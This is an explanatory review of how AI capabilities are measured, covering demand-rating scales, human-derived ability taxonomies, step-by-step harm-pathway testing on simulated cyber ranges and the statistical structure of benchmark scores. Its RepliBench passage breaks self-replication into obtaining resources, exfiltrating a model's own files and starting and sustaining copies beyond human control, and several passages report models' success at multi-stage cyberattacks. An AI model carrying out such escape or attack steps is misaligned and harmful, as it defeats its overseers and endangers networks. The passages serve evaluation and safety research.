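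The taxonomy has proved more useful for finding gaps in research. Three language models labelled 15,934 papers from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and a fourth model arbitrated when they disagreed too much. Semantic language competence was a direct subject of 22.3% of the papers and reasoning of 21.3%, but six domains, including theory of mind, creativity and moral reasoning, each reached less than 2%. Coverage could also be uneven within a domain. All 100 papers on moral reasoning dealt with moral judgment, but only 11 dealt with acting on a judgment. A battery assembled from this literature would have many tests of reasoning and very few of moral conduct.

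### Rating items by the abilities they demand

Even a good list of abilities doesn't specify which items test which ability, and most items require several. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) addresses this by rating every item on every ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

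The method has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, three kinds of metacognition, and "mind modelling", which is close to theory of mind. Five are for knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences, and of everyday life.

The last two scales measure features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. Volume is how long a competent person would need for the item, on a logarithmic scale. A model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a multiple-choice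 question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, for a demand of level 5 or above. A written rubric describes the levels and gives three example items for each. Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings, far more than human experts could have supplied at reasonable cost. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of propensities in AI systems, represents each item in the same way, as a list of 18 numbers.

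To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then worked towards a consensus through the Delphi method, a structured way of reconciling expert judgments. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o apply the scales in much the same way, but weaker evidence that the levels are correct, and Zhou and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for them.

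The ratings are informative before anyone tests a model. The ADeLe Team compared what the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the items demanded. For nine of the 14, no ability was both claimed and measured. SciBench had the best match, with two abilities both claimed and measured out of five that were claimed or measured. The standard is strict, because a benchmark needs items across a range of levels to count as measuring an ability. TimeQA, meant to test reasoning about time, did badly partly because nearly all its items make low demands. A Civil Service examination meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable skill in many other areas.

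### Reading an ability level off the success curve

The next step is to turn a model's passes and failures into an ability level on each scale. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the natural science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta.

A model can fail a physics item because its logic is weak, so they first had to reduce interference from other abilities. At each level of the science scale, they kept only items on which no other demand was higher. That left 3,785 of the 16,108 items. They then calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Llama.

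An ability of 4.3 means that Llama passes about half the items at level 4.3. On a curve with a slope of 1, it would pass 79% of items at level 3 and 33% at level 5. With a slope of 2, the figures would be 93% and 20%.

The filter also doesn't remove all interference. It keeps items on which another demand is equally high, so a model may fail a level-4 science item because the item also requires level-4 logic.

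The main advantage of an ability level over a percentage score is that it doesn't depend on how many hard items the battery contains. Llama's average on the selected science items was 62%. Repeating the 699 level-5 items 500 times would bring that average below 40%, but the success rate at each level and Llama's ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

An ADeLe profile uses only the model's own results, so the level, unlike a score on Epoch AI's index, doesn't depend on how other models perform. It does depend on how the rater scores the items, so if GPT-4o rated every science item half a level too high, every model's science ability would also come out half a level too high.

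Across the 15 models, from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek's distilled models, knowledge levels depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic, on picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, on mind modelling, although only about 300 items tested this. Differences in how demanding the tests are may also explain some of the conflicting claims about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published study, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

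### Working one item through

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, nothing is both a C and a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? Nothing does, because A could lie entirely inside E, entirely outside it, or partly in both. They suggest that such an item might have a demand of 4 on logical reasoning and 0 on mind modelling. For this illustration, its demand is also 0 on quantitative reasoning and 1 on attention, and the model is invented:

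| | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Attention | Mind modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model has more than enough of three abilities but is two levels short on logic, so its profile predicts that it will fail and shows why. Raising its logic to 5 would probably turn the failure into a success, while raising its attention would make no difference. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is only 1.25.

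Another of their examples is the Sally–Anne task, which psychologists use to test children's understanding of false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it, and the correct answer is the basket. This item might demand 4 on mind modelling and nothing on quantitative reasoning. The same invented model would probably fail it too, but because it lacks a different ability. A total score would record both failures in the same way.

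### Predicting success on new tasks

Subtracting demands from abilities is easy to follow, but Zhou and colleagues got better predictions from a program they call an assessor. Each model has its own assessor, trained on that model's past results. The assessor uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will pass. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

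They compared it with two other assessors that had no access to the ratings. One was also a random forest but used word embeddings, which are numerical representations of the words in the question. The other was a smaller Llama model that they had trained to predict success from the text of the questions.

The measure of accuracy is AUROC. Take one item that the model passed and one that it failed, both at random: AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave the passed item the higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Predicting the model's average score for every item also gives 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between items at all. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

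| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the trained Llama at separating passes from failures, but their predicted probabilities were closer to actual success rates. The average gap was about 1 percentage point, compared with about 4 for the trained Llama. Once the items had ratings, training with them took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained Llama.

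ADeLe's advantage in discrimination appears on unfamiliar material and grows with distance from the training data. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. This advantage is the best evidence for ADeLe, because a buyer or regulator usually wants to know how a system will perform on tasks that are not in the battery.

Microsoft's summary gives about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82. An AUROC of 0.88 also does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

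The drop was larger for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The leading models are now reasoning models much stronger than o1, so the method may predict worst for the systems people most want to know about. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of very hard items and to combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks don't cover. They expect a better selection of items to close much of the gap, but they haven't yet shown that it does. For stronger models, they suggest a second rubric that would divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

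Zhou and colleagues found that the six most useful dimensions predicted about as well as all 18, so good predictions do not show that there are 18 separate abilities. They also attribute an important part of the predictability to atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not abilities. The results support rating items by what makes them difficult, but give less support to this particular list of dimensions.

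### Whether human categories fit AI systems

The main objection to all of these methods is that categories made for people may not suit machines. CHC theory groups narrow abilities together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. The same abilities may not go together in a system with a different structure and history. GPT-5 may be an example. It received all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes judging whether two made-up words rhyme. In working memory, it received full marks for text and none for sound, so its total of 4 out of 10 doesn't accurately describe its memory for either.

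Some supporters of profiles accept part of this objection. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that artificial systems probably have processes that people lack. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI, although Hendrycks and colleagues give each a tenth of the total. A battery limited to human categories could also miss an ability that no human has.

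Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any test of generality has to start from them. Burnell and colleagues add that the faculties in their taxonomy describe what a system accomplishes, not how. A system that recalls a conversation from last month has the relevant ability whether it uses a brain, a database or something else. They offer the taxonomy as a practical starting point that later evidence can correct. These replies work best when the question is whether a system can do what people do. They are less convincing when the aim is to explain why a system failed, because that requires categories that correspond to something in the system.

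The ADeLe Team argues instead that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, provided that researchers use it to predict results and keep the dimensions that help. ADeLe's own list draws on research into animals and AI as well as human psychology. The team also says that the taxonomies of Hendrycks and Burnell can't explain or predict performance well because they lack general scales. That may be true, but neither group has published a prediction test that would show it.

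Testing predictions is probably the best answer to the objection, because it replaces an argument about whether "reasoning" means the same thing in people and machines with an empirical question. But it also weakens the original view, because if many taxonomies predict about equally well, successful predictions can't show that any one of them identifies the real components of a system's ability. They would show that a profile is useful, which is enough for an evaluator who wants to anticipate failures but not for a developer who wants to know what to repair.

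A narrower objection applies even if human categories fit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, credits CHC theory with fixing the list of domains independently of whoever makes a claim about AGI. But someone still has to adapt the human tests, weight the domains and decide what memory and which kinds of input a system may use, and these choices can change the result. For example, McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make them two domains. Merging those two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%.

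Burnell and colleagues do not expect a profile to be enough for decisions about deployment. They consider it critical to test a system in the workflows where people will use it, and they see cognitive tests as a way to explain the failures those trials reveal.

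## The case for whole tasks and harm pathways

People who use evaluation results usually have a specific decision to make, such as whether to release a model, restrict access to it or give it a particular job. Supporters of whole-task testing start from that decision. A journal that wants an AI system to check published findings needs to know whether the system can finish a check, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a system could carry out an entire attack. On this view, the natural components of a battery are the steps of the work.

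An evaluator can score both the steps of a task and its final result. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) does this for ordinary research. In each of its 39 items, an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) tries to replicate a claim from the social or behavioural sciences on new data that it must find itself. The benchmark scores the whole replication as a pass or fail, and it also has 3,128 checkpoints across three stages, about 80 per item. Two agents that both fail overall can have very different checkpoint records if one went wrong at the start and the other near the end.

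### Choosing the steps

For dangerous work, the list of steps depends on who might cause the harm. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators identify the decision, describe the threat and a concrete scenario, work out which abilities would make a critical difference to the attacker, and only then set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. The team worked at Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations and is now called Irregular.

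Their running example is an official who must decide whether to allow a system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. If the official is worried only about the infrastructure's own employees, neither general programming nor researching the target from outside is a critical ability, the latter because employees already know the target. The main concern is whether the system helps them move from machine to machine inside the network and cause damage, and the threshold might be success in 10% of attempts. The battery can omit a test of outside research, which it would need if the concern were outside attackers. A list of abilities drawn from psychology gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

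Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worked this out on a larger scale in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, such as phishing and malware. A standard security-industry model divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to acting on the final objective. The team looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative resources needed.

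Bottlenecks matter to Rodriguez and colleagues because they think the main danger of AI in this field is that it makes expensive stages of an attack cheap. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of expert work, 80 of them in one stage. Halving the time for that stage saves 40 days, while halving the time for everything else saves only 10. A test of the cheap stages could therefore show a large improvement that hardly changes what attackers can afford.

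The team chose 50 unpublished challenges that covered the bottlenecks and gave the model 30 commands for each. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are consistent with groups of 9 to 16 challenges. If so, the 11% and 6% each represent one solved challenge, and the differences between groups are only suggestive. The differences are still useful because existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often left out avoiding detection, where this model did best.

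The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, applied the same idea to the danger of a model copying itself and spreading outside human control. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's own files out, starting copies on new computers and keeping those copies running, and tests these with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when the researchers counted only the hardest versions. The researchers concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, partly because the models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

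Requiring at least one success in ten attempts is a lenient standard. A model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of meeting it. The standard is reasonable for a step that a system can repeat unnoticed, but not for one where the first failure would alert somebody.

Both sets of results are now out of date, since models in 2026 have completed whole simulated attacks. The method of decomposition is less dated, but it doesn't establish how scores on separate steps relate to success on the whole task.

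### From step scores to a finished task

Suppose a pathway has 32 steps and a system passes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the system gets one try at each, its chance of completing all of them is 0.9³², or about 3%. At 99% per step, the chance is 72%. The system would need to pass each step about 98% of the time to complete the pathway half the time.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The exact rule is:

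P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

A narrow test measures something else, the chance of passing step 20 from a clean start. The chance of passing it after 19 earlier steps may be higher or lower. Five versions of the 32-step pathway show how much this matters:

| Assumption | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% on every step, one try each | 3% |
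| 90% on every step, with one retry | 72% |
| 90% on every step, unlimited retries, but half of all failures end the run | 18% |
| 99% on every step in half the runs, 81% in the other half | 36% |
| 99.9% on 31 steps, 5% on the other | 5% |

One retry raises a step's chance of success from 90% to 99%, if the system notices the failure and the second try is independent of the first. Retrying individual steps is much more effective than repeating the whole attempt. Ten complete runs with a 3% chance each give only about a 30% chance of at least one success. Retries help less when a defender is watching for failures. In the third row, a defender who catches half the failures limits the chance of finishing to 18%, no matter how many times the attacker retries.

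The fourth row shows dependence between steps. Steps still succeed 90% of the time on average, but failures cluster in certain runs, for instance those where the system misunderstood the network at the beginning. More runs therefore have no failures, and the chance of finishing is about ten times as high as in the first row. Dependence can also lower the chance of finishing. If a system passes 90% of steps from a clean start but only 80% when it has to work with the results of its own earlier steps, it will finish fewer than one run in a thousand.

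In the last row, the average step score is 97%. A system that scored 97% on every step would finish the task 38% of the time, but the one hard step lowers that to 5%, which is why evaluators look for bottlenecks.

Steps also have no natural size. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated attack whose 32 steps fall into nine milestones. A 90% chance of passing each milestone would give a 39% chance of completing the attack, compared with 3% if the 90% applied to each step. A step score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how finely they divided the work.

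### Two levels of cyber test

That simulated attack is The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers build for practice attacks. AISI also tests the same models on narrow cyber tasks, so its results are the best public evidence on how far skills carry over to whole attacks. The testers instruct the models to attack, so the results show capability, not what a model would do unasked.

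The narrow suite has about 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Each is a self-contained problem in which the model must find and exploit a weakness. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, testers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then estimated the models' time horizons at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, these horizons appeared to be doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9.

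Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but the suite could no longer measure by how much. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable with older ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

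The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. The results of that spring look like this side by side:

| | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 73% of attempts at expert tasks | 3 of 10 runs completed, average of 22 steps |
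| Claude Opus 4.6, April | Below Mythos Preview | No run completed, average of 16 steps |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | All six of the longest tasks | 6 of 10 runs completed |
| GPT-5.5, May | Five of the six longest tasks | 3 of 10 runs completed |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had done so before.

The April runs can be used to roughly check the assumption that steps are independent and equally hard. Under that assumption, finishing 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96% on each step, and failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, since the ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The failures therefore seem to have come later than the assumption predicts, which would happen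 if some later steps were much harder than the rest. However, ten runs is a small sample, and a run can also stop because it reaches the limit of 100 million tokens.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. By then AISI was building harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

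On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

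These runs came close to a whole harm pathway but left out parts. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and the network had automated protection but no security staff. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests probably now need active defenders, which would make them much more expensive and make the results depend on the defenders' skill.

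### How well narrow scores predict whole attacks

Narrow scores broadly predict success at whole attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The top two were also the first two models to complete The Last Ones. Their order was reversed there, with Mythos Preview finishing 3 of its 10 runs and GPT-5.5 at first finishing only 2, but a difference of one run is too small to rank them.

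Narrow-task scores match range results less closely for open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of the narrow suite, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. Both did worse on the range than their narrow scores suggested. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

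Narrow scores can also miss an improvement. Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks (single tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (single tasks) | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection (single tasks) | 51% | 52% |
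| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Two of the three single-task scores had little or no room to rise, and the third did not change, yet success on multi-stage scenarios more than doubled. Irregular's article *CyScenarioBench* offers an explanation for results of this kind. It says the scenarios test "orchestration", which includes choosing between routes, keeping track of a changing network and recovering from one's own mistakes. It also says that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, though it gives no data for this.

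Small gains on each step could produce a similar jump when multiplied together. If a scenario had ten independent steps, a rise from 88% to 95% on each would take the completion rate from 28% to 60%. The published results can't distinguish this from a real gain in orchestration, because they don't include scores for the individual steps inside the scenarios. They do suggest that avoiding detection was not what limited the older model on these scenarios, since the score for avoiding detection hardly changed.

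Whole tasks don't necessarily predict one another either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones but failed every run of Zero Energy. An evaluator who treated the first range as a general measure of attacking ability would have overestimated the model's performance on the second.

### A biology trial beside the written tests

The gap between narrow tests and whole tasks may be larger when people have to do part of the work by hand. On AISI's written questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Frontier models far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up quickly in chemistry. AISI noted that matching the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give takes far more than knowledge.

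From June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices to test whether such knowledge helps in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). One group could use language models and the other only the internet. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a longer virology procedure. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

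The primary outcome was completion of the core procedure, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved (p = 0.759). Judging by the written tests alone, one might have expected the language-model group to do clearly better.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because only about nine people finished in total. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two percentages, runs from about 9 points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the language-model group. The trial therefore can't rule out that access to a language model almost doubles the completion rate.

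The step scores contained more information. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with a model also tended to get further within each task. These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

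The written questions tested a model working alone, whereas the trial required a beginner to know what to ask, judge the answer and physically carry it out. The comparison group already had the internet. A model could know far more than an expert and still be of little use to someone who can't describe what went wrong. The trial used models from mid-2025, so we can't infer much from it about how much current ones would help. But it is good evidence that high scores on written questions aren't enough to show that a novice could complete the work.

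### The model and the software around it

Scores on long tasks partly reflect the scaffold, also called the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the system has to work out the rules by acting. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

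The 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from progress by the model. The same model falls well short of a complete solution with one harness and scores close to the maximum with the other. The Standard score is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's software, and to anyone assessing a harm pathway, because an attacker can choose whichever harness works best.

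Changing the harness can also change which model scores highest. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use "skills", documents that set out a procedure for a certain kind of task. At first the agent sees only a skill's name and a short description. Its score, between 0 and 1, combines whether it opened the relevant document, how much of the procedure it followed and whether it avoided forbidden actions. The researchers ran eight models on 177 tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.5 led in Claude Code with 0.613 but scored 0.503 in Codex, where Claude Opus 4.8 led with 0.559.

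The step scores help explain the totals. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 had a total of 0.267, less than half of Claude Opus 4.8's 0.597. GLM-5.1 opened the document in only 32% of runs, compared with 94% for Opus 4.8, but once they had opened it, both models followed the same share of the procedure, 0.638. In Codex, GLM-5.1 opened it in 71% of runs and its total rose to 0.421. A developer who saw only the totals might have tried to improve GLM-5.1's instruction following, when its main problem in Claude Code was recognising that a procedure applied.

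### What a whole-task score leaves unexplained

Without such scores, a failed attack on a range is as hard to diagnose as a failed SWE-bench item. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in April 2026. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial systems. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

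More realistic tests can make it harder to count the steps a model completes. The Last Ones has 32 steps because its designers planted a route through the network. Zero Energy has no planted route, so nobody could write a complete list of steps in advance and count how many a model had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there may have been near misses or dead ends, and the completion rate would be zero either way.

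A study that settled how well components predict whole tasks would need scores at both levels for the same models, with the same harness and token limits. Evaluators would test each step of a range separately from a clean start, then run the whole range. They would also start some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already complete, because a model that always fails at step 12 never reaches step 13 in a full run. Before the full runs, they would publish a prediction for each model based on its step scores, with an allowance for retries. ADeLe's demand ratings, which already predict success on single items, could supply a competing prediction, as could a general index such as Epoch AI's. The predictions would need to be tested on models and ranges that nobody had used to develop them.

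If the step scores predicted completion accurately, evaluators could rely on cheap narrow tests for most purposes. If models consistently finished less often than predicted, evaluators could use the runs that started partway through to help find out why. A model that fails step 20 even when testers have prepared the network lacks the skill for that step, while a model that fails it only after doing the first 19 steps itself has trouble with its own accumulated errors or with keeping track of a long task.

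Ten runs per model would be too few. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%, whereas 30 in 100 would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. By AISI's figures, a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 100 runs for each of 15 models would cost roughly $130,000 at that price. An equivalent laboratory study would need far more than 153 participants, because so few novices complete the procedure with or without help.

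## Whether scores reveal one ability or several

If one ability accounted for nearly all the differences between systems, a general index would predict the results of range runs about as well as a full set of step scores. If several abilities mattered, the index would fail to identify systems that are strong overall but weak at one step. Researchers study the correlations between test scores to find out which is true. Psychologists have studied human scores this way for more than a century and still disagree about what the results mean.

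### The dispute over human tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or g, produced the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the argument that followed. Louis Thurstone objected in 1938 that one number hides distinct abilities worth measuring. John Carroll's 1993 survey combined both positions in the three-level hierarchy that CHC theory now uses. The first principal component of a human test battery typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation.

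Godfrey Thomson raised a different objection in 1916, arguing that tests can correlate without any general ability if they draw on overlapping sets of small, independent elements. Suppose there are 100 elements and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests share 36 elements on average, so their scores correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. A single general factor could produce the same correlation.

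Thomson's argument separates two meanings of "general factor". A statistical general factor summarizes the tendency of scores to rise and fall together, while a causal one is a single capacity that makes them do so. Human g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and versions of it from independently built batteries correlate above 0.95. Neither fact shows that g is a cause, because an average over many of Thomson's elements would also be stable and predictive. Epoch AI applies the same distinction to AI with its "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

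### Six possible structures

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compare six structures that could lie behind a battery's scores:

- **Independent factors:** each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others.
- **One general factor:** a single ability explains everything the items have in common.
- **Correlated factors:** each benchmark has its own ability, and these abilities are related.
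- **Hierarchy:** a general factor influences the benchmark abilities, which in turn influence the items.
- **Bifactor:** a general factor and a benchmark-specific factor both act directly on each item, and none of the factors are related.
- **Correlated bifactor:** the same, except that the specific factors may be related to one another.

The bifactor formula for a system's result on one item is:

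y = (λ_g × g) + (λ_s × s) + ε

Here g is the system's general ability and s is its value on the factor specific to that item's benchmark. The loadings λ_g and λ_s express how strongly the item depends on each, and ε is whatever affects that item alone. The specific factor measures how much better or worse a system does on the benchmark than its general ability would predict, not how good it is at the benchmark overall.

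Several structures can fit the same correlations perfectly. In the battery of two coding tests and two history tests, the correlations are 0.8 within a subject and 0.2 across subjects. A bifactor structure with general loadings of 0.447 and specific loadings of 0.775 fits these, giving 0.447² = 0.2 across subjects and 0.2 + 0.775² = 0.8 within them. Correlated factors also fit if each test has a loading of 0.894 and the two abilities correlate at 0.25. A hierarchy in which each ability correlates at 0.5 with g fits too, because it gives the same correlation between the abilities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

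With more tests, the hierarchical and bifactor structures start to make different predictions. In a hierarchy, g affects an item only through the benchmark ability, so the ratio of general to specific influence is the same for every item in a benchmark. In a bifactor structure, each item can have its own ratio. Because of this extra freedom, a bifactor structure fits any data, including noise, at least as closely as a hierarchy does, so close fit alone is a poor reason to prefer it.

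### Over 4,000 models on six benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues tested the six structures on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran open-weight models through the same six benchmarks. They used 4,287 submissions up to March 2025. The benchmarks were IFEval (instructions that a program can check), MuSR (reasoning that combines clues without strict logic), BBH (varied difficult reasoning tasks), GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of MATH.

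Together the benchmarks have more than 20,000 items, too many to analyse at once. The researchers therefore drew a small sample of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times. They measured fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 0 for a structure no better than assuming that all items are unrelated, and 1 for a perfect fit. Psychologists usually look for at least 0.95. They also measured how well each structure predicted results held out of the fit, using AUROC. The medians were:

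| Structure | Fit (CFI) | Prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Independent factors fit very badly, so the benchmarks have a lot in common. A single general factor accounts for most of the improvement in fit. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts little better than guessing, which Hardy and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They prefer the plain bifactor structure because it fits and predicts well.

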